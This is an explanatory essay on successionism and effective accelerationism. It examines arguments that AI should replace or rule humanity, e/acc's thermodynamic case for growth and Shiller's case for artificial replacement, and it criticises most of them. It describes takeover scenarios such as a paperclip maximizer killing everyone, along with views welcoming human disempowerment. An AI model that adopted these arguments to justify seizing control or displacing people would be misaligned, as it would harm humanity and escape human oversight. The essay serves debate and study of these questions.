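# Successionism, effective accelerationism and whether people admire power only when it is benevolent

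## Who are the successionists and effective accelerationists?

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for artificial minds to replace humanity in controlling the future. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement, begun in 2022, that wants technology, above all artificial intelligence, developed as fast as possible. Its founders justify this with arguments about thermodynamics and markets. A more ordinary idea, opposed to both, is that people welcome a very powerful actor only if they expect it to preserve what they value.

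The argument is mostly about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's "rightful heir". Many of them think it wrong even to attempt alignment, which means making an AI pursue what its makers, its users or humanity want. Samuel met them at a symposium in New York, where not everyone accepted the label. Some were transhumanists, who want to use technology to give people longer lives, sharper minds and eventually the ability to copy their minds into computers ("uploading"). Others were posthumanists, who want to create beings that are no longer human. A biologist wanted to merge people with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would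 be fine if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human text and the human spirit would live on in them.

In a handover, by contrast, humanity survives but deliberately gives an AI the final say over its future. "Handoverism" is the view that humanity should do this. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for handing over most high-stakes decisions, but only to AIs that are aligned, coherent and well tested.

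### One superintelligence, four outcomes

Suppose that a superintelligence exists. Humans might rule it, live under it, merge with it or vanish.

| Outcome | Who welcomes it | Who objects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans rule it | People who want AI to remain a tool, among them many e/acc supporters | Successionists, who think it wrong to hold down a being that may matter more than its keepers |
| Humans live under it | Handoverists, if the AI is benevolent; successionists, if it is valuable enough | People who want self-government even at the price of a worse-run world |
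| Humans merge with it | Transhumanists; posthumanists, as a stage on the way | People who want to keep the species roughly as it is |
| Humans vanish | Successionists, if what remains is valuable enough; e/acc's founders profess indifference | Nearly everyone else, including handoverists |

An aligned AI could be a tool, a ruler or a partner, so "aligned" does not mean "under human control".

Merging with AI may also be less of a separate option than it looks. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that people have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, and that merging with an AI would mean rewiring the brain until it was hardly one's own. He also notes that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess engine could beat an engine alone, but after that the human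 added nothing. If the same happens elsewhere, merged beings will fall behind pure AIs and end up living under them.

The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, argues that an uploaded mind would not be the person who was uploaded. Computers could run one copy of the upload in France and another in China, and one person cannot be in both places at once. Anyone who accepts this argument will see mass uploading as a way for humans to vanish while believing that they have merged with machines. Transhumanists who hope to upload themselves must reject the argument.

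Living under an AI is also a matter of degree. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. A population might run its own households and towns for centuries while an AI alone decided whether to settle other planets.

### Power, moral worth and benevolence

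When somebody calls a future AI "superior", the word can mean at least three things.

Power is the ability to achieve one's aims, whatever they are. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has enormous power, but it is hard to find anything else in it to admire. In Alexander's version, it kills everyone and converts the galaxy into paperclips, and it has no consciousness, art or philosophy.

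Moral worth is how much a being's own life and experience count. Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, so their lives have moral worth, perhaps as much as human lives do, but people would still be right to fight them off.

The aliens lack benevolence, which is a powerful actor's readiness to protect and promote what those under its power value. The AIs in "AI 2040", a scenario for a good future with superintelligence, have it. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) summarises the scenario as one in which humans willingly hand all power to trustworthy, "virtuous" AIs that then run the world. Such an AI might treat people very well but have no inner life, and it would then be benevolent without having much moral worth of its own.

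In practice, people blur these meanings. Samuel reports the successionist belief that AIs could become "our moral superiors", which might mean that their lives would count for more or that they would behave better. Alexander blurs them too when he remarks that aliens bent on killing humanity are "not as superior to us as they think". This remark judges the aliens' conduct, and someone who meant the richness of their experience could accept it and remain a successionist. So when people admire a powerful AI, it is unclear which of the three they admire. Some may admire none of them and feel at ease only because they expect humans to stay in control.

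### From "mind children" to the "biological bootloader"

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave successionism its family metaphor in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which presented intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and their replacement of us as a kind of inheritance. Older arguments for accepting human extinction had different motives. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* contrasts successionists with philosophical pessimists, who think human life holds too much suffering, and with radical environmentalists, who want to save the rest of nature from people. Moravec's followers instead expect there to be more life, in the form of machines.

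A colder version came from the British philosopher Nick Land, who wrote in the 1990s that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". An essay by a writer named Lê, quoted in Mind Matters (2026), reads the line as joyous. In this reading, Land cares about an inhuman knowledge of reality rather than human betterment, and people can best contribute by getting out of the way. The current got its name later, from the critic Benjamin Noys, who coined "accelerationism" more than a decade ago. His *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) defines it as a cultural movement that embraces technology to break through to a future after capitalism. The movement had a left wing and a right wing, and Noys treats Land as the chief figure of the right.

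The best-known episode is a quarrel between two friends, the Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account, and places the quarrel beside a fire pit at a Napa Valley resort in July 2015, during Musk's 44th birthday party. Its sources include two of the guests. Page predicted that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist" (more usually "speciesist"), a person who favours humans over future digital life-forms.

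Other accounts differ on the date and place of the argument. *The control key* (2023), an article in *TIME*, puts it at Musk's birthday party in 2013, a date that Fortune (2023) attributes to the biographer Walter Isaacson. According to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026), Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that it happened in 2015. But the testimony quoted in The Ringer (2026) places it at Page's home. The year 2015 has better support because Musk's testimony agrees with the reporting from the party, and because Musk says the insult is the reason OpenAI exists, and the company was founded late that year.

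Accounts differ on what Page argued, which matters more than where he argued it. In the account by Metz and colleagues, the best intelligence wins, so what counts is success in a contest. In *The control key*, Page asks why consciousness in a machine would not be just as valuable as in a human, which is a claim about moral worth. Musk testified that Page said the death of all humans "will be fine as long as AI survives". This is the harshest version, and it comes from Page's opponent in the argument, at a trial where it supported Musk's account of why he helped to found OpenAI. Torres also attributes to Page the belief that if people let digital minds be free, the outcome is "almost certain to be good". That wording comes from a summary by the physicist Max Tegmark, which does not specify for whom the outcome would be good.

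In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as "Based Beff Jezos", founded e/acc. Drawing on thermodynamics, he argues that the universe drives toward ever more intelligent systems and that people should help this process along. He has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and on its website, as quoted by Alexander, the movement claims "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". Noys traces some of these ideas to Land and some to science fiction.

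The successionists began to meet as a group a little later. In June 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in a San Francisco mansion on the "worthy successor", his term for an AI so valuable that humans should be content to let it determine the future. The New York symposium that Samuel attended followed that September, at the New York Academy of Sciences.

By the autumn of 2026 the argument was public. On September 9 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) warned in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. On October 5 Musk, who had once told Page that he was pro-human, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that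 starts a computer's main system and is not needed afterward. The AI critic Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI read it similarly. The post fits that reading, though in it Musk did not call for removing anyone.

In a dispute with the psychologist Steven Pinker that same week, Alexander wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Some readers took this as a preference for human disempowerment. In November the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described an employee of a large AI lab who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule everyone. He told her that this was not his preferred outcome, but that he was more afraid of everyone dying. David Shapiro, who used to believe in succession, called the arguments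 for it compelling but rejected them in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026).

### Where the two camps part

Verdon belongs to both camps, since he wants speed and does not mind what replaces the human body, but neither position requires the other. E/acc is mainly a view about pace, and many of its supporters want only economic growth and light regulation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but he argues for AI because of the abundance it will bring to people. Samuel counts him among the prominent figures who have "come on board", along with Garry Tan, head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, who put "e/acc" in his social media biography and invested in Verdon's company. She adds OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me". These examples are good evidence that the three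 men favour speed, but weak evidence that any of them wants humanity replaced.

Many successionists are in no hurry. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres quotes, argues that if the resources that keep humans alive could sustain artificial creatures with better lives, humans should engineer their own extinction. His argument depends on how good those lives would be, and it gives no reason to build the creatures quickly or badly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the best-known opponents of the race to superintelligence, has said that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable way, to get godlike minds that care about each other and have fun. Those conditions are demanding, and a race is a poor way to meet them. In an interview with the NonZero Newsletter, Faggella also discussed succession scenarios to avoid.

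### Is "successionism" too narrow a word?

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (October 2026) argues that the term "AI successionism" covers only people who would build separate AIs to displace humanity. It therefore obscures a larger group who reject that idea but still want posthumans to supplant the species, and who want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist" and describes a two-step programme of creating or becoming a posthuman species and then replacing humanity with it. A person who accepts the first step but rejects the second holds what Torres calls the "coexistence view". Torres considers this view implausible because biological humans would be useless to the posthumans and would consume resources that the posthumans could use for other things.

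The complaint about the word is partly fair, because a reader who knew only the term "successionist" would overlook Altman, who has said that people must merge with machines to survive and has signed up to have his brain preserved for uploading. But "transhumanist" and "posthumanist" already describe the people left out, and Samuel's article uses both terms. Using one word for all of them would obscure the difference between wanting humans to change and wanting them to be replaced.

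The examples are not enough to support the charge of pro-extinctionism. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that digital minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", and that they carry risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. Amodei's hope would lead to extinction only if posthumans behaved as Torres predicts, and that depends on how benevolent they are. Humans have wiped out many species that were in their way, but they also pay to keep nature reserves. If Torres's prediction is right, the coexistence view would lead to a result that its holders do not want. That is a serious objection to the view, but it does not show that they want extinction. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, similarly calls the pairing of transhumanism with antihumanism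 a "false symmetry".

Torres makes a stronger point about the word "humanity", distinguishing terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. A person who counts posthuman descendants as "humanity" can sincerely oppose human extinction while caring only about the final kind. In 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated at length, said yes, and added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

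## Does thermodynamics tell us to build ever greater civilisations?

In July 2022 Verdon and a pseudonymous co-founder, bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that derives the movement's aims from physics. Their argument has seven steps:

1. Life began through dissipative adaptation. The term comes from the physicist Jeremy England, whose hypothesis is that matter driven by an energy source can drift toward arrangements that absorb and dissipate that energy well.
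2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it into more entropy (roughly, disorder).
3. Evolution is a special case, since anything that copies itself adds to the number of things consuming free energy.
4. Intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation, because a creature that recognises patterns can find more resources. Consciousness appears once intelligence grows large and layered enough.
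5. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism sends resources to the ones most useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
6. Markets find new uses for energy better than central control does, because no planner can observe or model enough of so chaotic a system. Heavy regulation suppresses variety and slows growth.
7. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation to capture free energy on ever larger scales, in time with non-biological minds and beyond the solar system.

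The steps of the argument describe how the world works until the last, which is a claim about what people should do. The argument also begins with matter turning free energy into entropy and ends with civilisations turning it into "utility", which is a different thing. An oil well that burns off its waste gas produces plenty of entropy and does nobody any good. Thermodynamics does not measure utility, so if utility is what matters, that value comes from outside the physics.

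### Faith in growth

Verdon and bayeslord describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process", and they want to hasten its end point, the "technocapital singularity". On Twitter, Verdon has called the movement "a meta-religion" and "a form of spirituality", and also "a memetic optimism virus" and "not a cult". Some of this is joking, since he built his following on memes. He was more earnest on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023 (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), where he recalled a "crisis of faith" about his youthful search for a few equations that would describe everything. He said that turning to thermodynamics had shifted his "faith in the universe".

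The authors come close to treating growth as sacred, as something people will not trade against other goods or question the purpose of. They value markets because markets speed growth, experiment because it keeps civilisation adaptable, and intelligence because it finds energy. They come nearest to naming a further purpose when they call life and intelligence a "very special state of matter" that ought to last and spread, but they do not say whose lives should go well. A civilisation with more free energy can do more of whatever it aims at, so valuing growth in this way is very nearly admiring power for its own sake.

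### Entropy and the Crooks relation

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer can see. The molecules of a drop of ink have vastly more ways to be spread through a glass of water than to sit in one corner, which is why ink spreads and does not gather again. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system tends to rise until the system reaches equilibrium. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. Sugar and sunlight hold a lot of it. A bath at room temperature holds plenty of energy, but almost none of it can do work. Living things keep themselves in order by using up free energy and giving off heat, which raises the entropy of their surroundings by more than they lower their own.

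In 1999 the physicist Gavin Crooks found a relation between the entropy a process releases and the odds of seeing it run backwards. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates it with billiards. On a table without friction, a shot produces no entropy, and a film of it would look equally natural in either direction. On a real table, the balls slow down and warm the cloth. The shot could run backwards only if the atoms of the cloth returned that heat as a well-timed push, which is extremely unlikely. The odds in favour of the forward process grow exponentially with the entropy released, so one unit makes it about 2.7 times as likely as its reverse, and ten units make it about 22,000 times as likely.

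Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that arrangements of matter that acquire more free energy and dissipate more heat are "exponentially more likely". The exponential in the Crooks relation concerns the probability of a process relative to its own reverse, whereas Verdon is comparing different futures. A glass that falls and breaks will almost certainly never reassemble itself, but this doesn't imply that the glass will fall, or that a larger glass would be more likely to fall because it would dissipate more heat.

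### A least cost for making a copy

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied this kind of reasoning to things that copy themselves. Suppose that each replicator makes copies at a rate *g*, and that a copy falls back into the ingredients it came from at a rate *d*. Copying is then the forward process and falling back is its reverse. England concluded that

total entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(*g*/*d*),

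where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit of entropy is Boltzmann's constant. If a replicator copies itself 1,000 times as fast as it decays, the minimum is ln(1000), or about 6.9. This is a tiny amount. A cell dissipates about 20 units when it splits a single molecule of ATP, its everyday fuel.

Three invented replicators show how little the formula settles:

| Replicator | Copies per hour (*g*) | Decays per hour (*d*) | Least entropy per copy | Actual entropy per copy | Net growth rate per hour |
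|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 7 | 0.999 |
| B | 1 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 700 | 0.999 |
| C | 1,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 7 | 999 |

All three obey the bound. B dissipates 100 times as much per copy as A but grows no faster, while C grows 1,000 times as fast as A without dissipating more per copy. England also concludes that thermodynamics limits only the ratio of the two rates, so net growth can be arbitrarily large while the minimum dissipation per copy stays fixed.

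One sentence in his paper does give e/acc some support. If two replicators are equally durable and equally orderly, he writes, the one that dissipates more heat "has the potential to grow accordingly faster". But this only raises the maximum growth rate, and a replicator may grow far more slowly than that. England also points out that a replicator can release less heat if it is simpler and more fragile. For a particular copying reaction that doubles the population every hour, he puts the minimum heat at 7 kilocalories per mole for RNA and 16 for DNA, which is much more durable. The reaction supplies only about 10, so RNA can copy itself this way but DNA can't, because it lasts too long. This advantage for less durable molecules is poor evidence of a bias toward "greater and smarter civilizations".

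England's most striking figures concern the bacterium *E. coli*, which can divide in 20 minutes. To find the least heat it must give off, he estimated how unlikely the reverse of division is. A new cell contains about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that hold proteins together, and a single bond takes about 600 years to break on its own. From this he calculated a minimum of about 67 billion units, or 42 per bond. The bacterium actually gives off about 220 per bond, which is less than six times the minimum. (England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, a preprint of the same work, had said less than three times, before he revised his model of how a cell might fall apart.)

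He thought this remarkably efficient. Yet he also wrote that the second law might allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster while giving off the same heat. The speed of its own machinery, such as the ribosomes that build its proteins, limits its growth. He told MIT News that bacteria were unlikely to evolve toward the fastest possible growth, because they have to do many things besides copy themselves.

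### Does the bound describe real replicators?

Artemy Kolchinsky argues in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) that physicists have misread the result and that no replicator can satisfy England's assumptions. England gives each individual a fixed chance of copying itself and a fixed chance of reverting to its ingredients, however many others there are. When Kolchinsky extends the bound to a population of *n*, the minimum entropy per copy becomes ln(*g*/*d*) + ln *n*. With *g*/*d* at 1,000, that is about 21 units in a population of a million and about 35 in a population of a trillion, and it rises without limit as *n* grows. But building one more copy of the same molecule involves a fixed, finite amount of entropy, so the assumptions contradict each other.

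The problem is the kind of decay that England assumed. A replicator helps to turn ingredients into copies of itself, and anything that speeds up a reaction also speeds up its reverse. The true reverse of copying is therefore "uncopying", in which one replicator helps to turn another back into ingredients. In Kolchinsky's simplest model, two replicators have to meet for this to happen, so the rate of uncopying rises with the square of the population, and no individual has a fixed chance of being uncopied.

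Real replicators usually decay by breaking down into waste, not by reverting to their ingredients. England knew this and used the rate of breakdown as a stand-in for the rate of reversion, assuming that reversion is even slower. Kolchinsky objects that nothing guarantees this. Copying RNA releases a by-product called pyrophosphate, and when there is enough of it around, RNA can revert at about a minute per building block, compared with about four years for ordinary breakdown.

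Even where the assumption holds, the formula may be useless, because the minimum it sets can be far below the entropy actually produced. *E. coli* die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation. If we use that rate for decay, the formula requires a dividing bacterium to produce at least 7.6 units of entropy. By England's own estimate, it produces about 330 billion.

Evolution fits the scheme no better. Verdon and bayeslord present it as a special case of a principle whose best-known formula leaves out selection. England's replicators grow exponentially in a closed container, and *Thermodynamics of Darwinian selection in molecular replicators* (2021) points out that replicators in that condition "do not experience selection". While there is food and room for all, a slow replicator keeps multiplying alongside a fast one. Selection requires something to remove the slow ones, and the paper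 derives a different bound for a system where steady dilution removes them.

None of this affects England's more general relation between how hard a change is to reverse and how much entropy it produces. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derived that relation again from different assumptions, and Kolchinsky uses the same theoretical framework as England.

### From a tree to the universe

Dissipative adaptation rests on later work, "Statistical Physics of Adaptation", which does compare different futures. It covers systems in surroundings at a steady temperature, where an outside source such as sunlight does work on them. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* finds no mistake in the derivation and explains what goes into it. One end state is more likely than another if it is closer to equilibrium with its surroundings, if the system can get there and back easily, if the routes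 to it dissipate more energy on average, and if that amount varies little from route to route. The e/acc argument uses only the average dissipation.

The equation leaves out factors that can decide the outcome. The essay describes a tree and its soil inside a barrier that only light and heat can cross. The tree turns some of the sunlight into sugar, then burns the sugar and gives off heat. Bare soil would have turned the same sunlight directly into heat, so the tree makes almost no difference to the total. A rotted tree is also closer to equilibrium than a living one, and the tree eventually dies. Similarly, Mercury is much smaller than Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy in total, yet it is lifeless. Predicting which planet will have life requires studying its chemistry, which biologists would have done without the equation.

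A civilisation that surrounded its star with solar panels would do better by this measure than a tree, because it would turn a great deal of starlight into heat instead of letting it cross empty space. But the equation does not give the probability that such a civilisation will arise. It also can't be applied to the universe as a whole, because as far as physicists know there is nothing outside the universe to drive it. England's hypothesis is still open, but it concerns driven matter under particular conditions and is far from a law of cosmic progress.

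### Fisher's theorem

Verdon and bayeslord support their claim that competition beats central control by citing the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their version, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness, so a civilisation that wants to adapt should preserve variance.

The rough idea is right. Suppose that half of a population grows by 1 per cent a year and the other half by 3 per cent. The average growth rate is 2 per cent, and it rises by about 0.01 percentage points a year as the faster-growing group becomes a larger share of the population. If everyone grew by 2 per cent, selection would not change the average.

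But Fisher's theorem concerns genetic variance, the part of the variation in fitness that offspring reliably inherit. A company that did well through luck passes nothing on. The theorem also covers only the change in average fitness that selection causes directly, as the geneticist George Price showed in 1972. If the environment gets worse, average fitness can fall even while selection pushes it up. This matters for a technology whose promoters expect it to transform everyone's environment.

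Fitness means only success in leaving descendants. In a tumour, the fastest-dividing cells take over without benefiting the patient. Selection also improves a population by letting many of its members fail. That is tolerable with start-ups, because others can learn from a bankruptcy. But if a badly built superintelligence could ruin everyone at once, there would be only one trial and no variance for selection to act on, so Fisher's theorem would give no reason to hurry into that trial.

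### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the physics were sound and the universe did favour civilisations that capture more energy, the e/acc argument would need a further premise, that people ought to promote whatever nature favours. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Hardly anyone accepts the e/acc premise in other cases. One reader of the e/acc notes replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer, explaining that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil and feed younger living things. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* mentions infant death, which nature favoured for most of history and which people have fought with great success.

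The same essay adds that someone who falls out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. If growth were a law of that kind, nobody would need to campaign for it. Verdon's answer is that growth is a statistical bias and that optimism and pessimism are partly self-fulfilling, so campaigning changes the odds. This is coherent, but it means he can't argue that growth is inevitable. Once people can change the odds, they need a reason to push in one direction rather than the other, and a statistical bias towards growth doesn't give them one.

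Sigal Samuel, whose Vox article described the successionists, criticises this way of thinking for reading a hidden purpose into nature. Verdon's remarks on the Lex Fridman Podcast support her criticism. He said that "the universe wants to produce more entropy" and that there is a direction in which the whole system "wants to go". A physicist can describe the same physics without saying that the universe wants anything. Disordered states far outnumber ordered ones, so matter usually ends up in them. Described this way, the physics contains no goal for people to follow.

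If the universe's purpose were literally to increase entropy, that purpose would be unattractive. Entropy is greatest when no free energy remains and nothing can live. Civilisation would be useful only for reaching that state sooner.

Supporters of e/acc have a better argument that doesn't rely on thermodynamics, which is that growth has been good for people. Fertiliser, hospitals, clean water and electric light all take energy, and poor countries suffer badly for lack of it. Verdon adds that people cooperate far more when the economy is growing than when it is shrinking and they must decide how to divide what is left. However, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that once people's needs are met, extra income does little for their wellbeing. It also raises the concern that an AI developed in an economy geared towards endless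 growth would learn to pursue growth at humanity's expense. The historical case for growth is still strong, but it justifies growth as a means to human welfare, so it doesn't support growth that leaves humans worse off or eliminates them.

A supporter could also say that the physics is only inspiration. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), a sympathetic newsletter article, reports Verdon's remark that e/acc is a framework that people can "fork", as programmers copy and alter one another's code. If the physics is only inspiration, a mistake about entropy can't refute the movement, but physics can't give it authority either. Verdon has wanted that authority. He said in the Fridman interview that "the laws of physics say that the future is going to be better", although physics has no measure of what is better.

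### A kind civilisation and a cruel one

If two civilisations around identical stars each capture all of their star's light, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and release it as heat at the same temperature, they produce entropy at the same rate. This is true even if people in one are free, healthy and fond of their neighbours, while the other runs on the forced labour of billions of conscious minds that its rulers keep in constant pain. Someone who judges civilisations by energy alone has to rate these two equally, and has to rate the cruel one higher if it also captures the light of a second, smaller star.

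The paperclip maximizer would do very well by this test, since it turns a whole galaxy to its purpose. Verdon and bayeslord would reply that such horrors would lose, because conscious minds and open competition beat the alternatives in the long run. It would be fortunate if they were right, but kindness would still matter to them only because it helped to capture energy. Their test would rate a cruel civilisation no worse than a kind one if it captured as much energy.

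The energy test probably appeals to people because energy use and human welfare have risen together for two centuries. Welfare is hard to measure, so people may treat energy use, which is easy to measure, as a proxy for it. The proxy fails once somebody pursues energy at the expense of welfare, as a superintelligence with the wrong goal might.

### Who still relies on the physics?

Many people who accept Verdon's conclusions do not need his derivation. O'Neill and colleagues list among e/acc's main arguments the claims that everything good comes from growth, that free markets are the best way to organise a technological society, that human wants are infinite, and that energy and intelligence should drive each other upwards for ever. All of these appear in the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. The last claim sounds like Verdon, but Andreessen does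 not use entropy to argue for abundance. He admires power for the good he expects of it and takes human control for granted, insisting that humans are and will remain the masters of their technology. Verdon's notes contain no promise that power will do good or that humans will stay in control.

There is little evidence about ordinary supporters, and most of it is anecdotal. A writer in Turing Church agrees that people should align themselves with the will of the universe, but he suspects that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's. He is drawn to e/acc by its optimism, its libertarian streak and its enthusiasm for space. Fridman, introducing Verdon to his listeners, said that e/acc's proponents see AI as a great social equaliser, which is a hope about human society.

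Verdon has not abandoned the physics. Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a later interview recorded for the documentary *Machine God*, includes a chapter of more than 20 minutes called "EAC Physics Framework". In the spring of 2026 he debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, on a podcast run by Andreessen's venture capital firm. Buterin's alternative, d/acc, would also accelerate technology, but more carefully, to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. According to its chapter list, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* covers thermodynamics, entropy and civilisation for about 20 minutes before a chapter headed "The core disagreement". They then discussed open-source hardware and whether anyone should slow AI down.

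## If an artificial mind were better than us, should it take our place?

A successionist can argue from moral worth instead of physics. If artificial minds could have much better lives than humans, a future full of them would be better, and perhaps humans ought to make room for them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, expects AIs to take over whether people like it or not, but the argument from moral worth would apply even if humans could easily keep control forever.

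### Shiller's case for replacement

Derek Shiller makes the fullest case for replacement in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in *Bioethics*. He starts by assuming that people will be able to build minds that resemble natural minds in every way that matters morally, so that an artificial creature could fall in love, feel joy or enjoy a mathematical theorem. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, not to be happy, so they age, want things they can't have and treat one another cruelly, but a designer need not copy these traits.

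Shiller then adds the moral principle that we ought to make a modest sacrifice when it would make the lives of later generations much better, even if it changes who those generations are. The last condition is needed because almost any large decision changes who will be born. Suppose that a country burns all its coal. People move to different towns, meet different partners and have children at different times, and after a century or two the population consists of people who would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are hard but worth living, none of them can say that burning the coal made them worse off, since they would otherwise never have been born. Most people still think that burning the coal was wrong, so it seems that we should care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be.

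That only supports a principle against harming the future, and Shiller needs one in favour of benefiting it. He thinks anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. The coal policy harms no particular person, so its fault must be that it leads to less well-being than the alternative, and passing up a much better future has the same fault. Besides, nearly every policy with distant effects does some harm along with the good, so a rule that counted only the harm would forbid almost all of them.

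The last premise is that spending land, energy and materials on humans is wasteful if the same resources could support artificial creatures with better lives. Humans need food, farmland and a lot of space, and their lives fall well short of the best possible. Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race".

He rules out force and suicide as means of replacing humanity. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, or could choose to have artificial children, and the last humans would have their artificial successors for company. He leaves open whether anyone has a duty to take part, and he would not stop anyone from having natural children. He says only that replacement is the "good and decent thing" for the species to do. In a footnote he adds that it seems about as plausible to phase out all other animal life too, because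 wild animals suffer so much.

Shiller considers the objection that imperfection makes life richer. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures whichever imperfections improve a life, including mortality or bad luck in love, and that it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. Medicine might instead perfect humans. Shapiro thinks people could use superintelligence to become "hyper-human", healthy and beautiful but still attached to the human form. But even perfected humans would need food, and Shiller expects designing a new creature to be easier than repairing an old one.

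He makes a more important concession when he discusses diversity. He argues that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do, but that if the human species has some value of its own, people could keep "a token number" of humans in small communities. So his argument is about where most of the resources should go, and it doesn't require human extinction. How few humans should remain depends on how scarce resources are.

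### What it would cost to leave humans the Earth

Suppose humans use all the sunlight that reaches Earth to produce 100 units of welfare a year, and AIs would produce 1,000 units from the same sunlight. These figures are invented to illustrate the large advantage for AIs that Shiller's argument requires.

Now suppose that the AIs can also leave Earth. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light reaches Earth's orbit, 150 million kilometres away, it is spread over a sphere with an area of 4π × (150 million km)². Earth blocks a disc with an area of π × (6,371 km)², so it catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the light. AIs that used all of the Sun's output would produce 2.2 billion times 1,000 units.

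| Who exists | Welfare from Earth's sunlight alone | Welfare if AIs can use the whole Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone, on Earth | 100 | 100 |
| AIs alone | 1,000 | 2,200,000,000,000 |
| Both | 550 (half the sunlight each) | 2,199,999,999,100 (humans keep Earth's share) |

Shiller's reasoning works on a single planet. Sharing Earth equally reduces total welfare by 450 units out of 1,000, and the total keeps rising as humans give up more. If the whole Sun is available, leaving humans all of Earth's sunlight reduces the total by 900 units out of 2.2 trillion, or about 0.00000004 per cent. That proportion barely changes if AIs are a million times better than humans at turning sunlight into welfare, because humans would still use only one part in 2.2 billion of the light.

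A successionist could object that AIs will start on Earth, where data centres and farms compete for land and power. That is true, but Shiller's peaceful method of replacement takes several generations, and minds as capable as the ones he imagines would probably reach space before the last humans died.

Shiller's premises therefore give a good reason to create new minds, if such minds are possible. To justify removing the existing ones, a successionist needs a further premise. It could be that humans and AIs cannot share the available resources, which looks false for any civilisation that can use the rest of the solar system. Or it could be that any gain in total welfare, however small relative to the whole, outweighs everything that humans want for themselves and their descendants. Someone who cares only about the total will accept this and choose the 900 units, which is nine times the welfare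 of the entire human race. But Shiller's own principle is that we should act when we can *greatly* improve the future while sacrificing *little* ourselves, and replacing us would improve the future by only a tiny fraction and would end our species.

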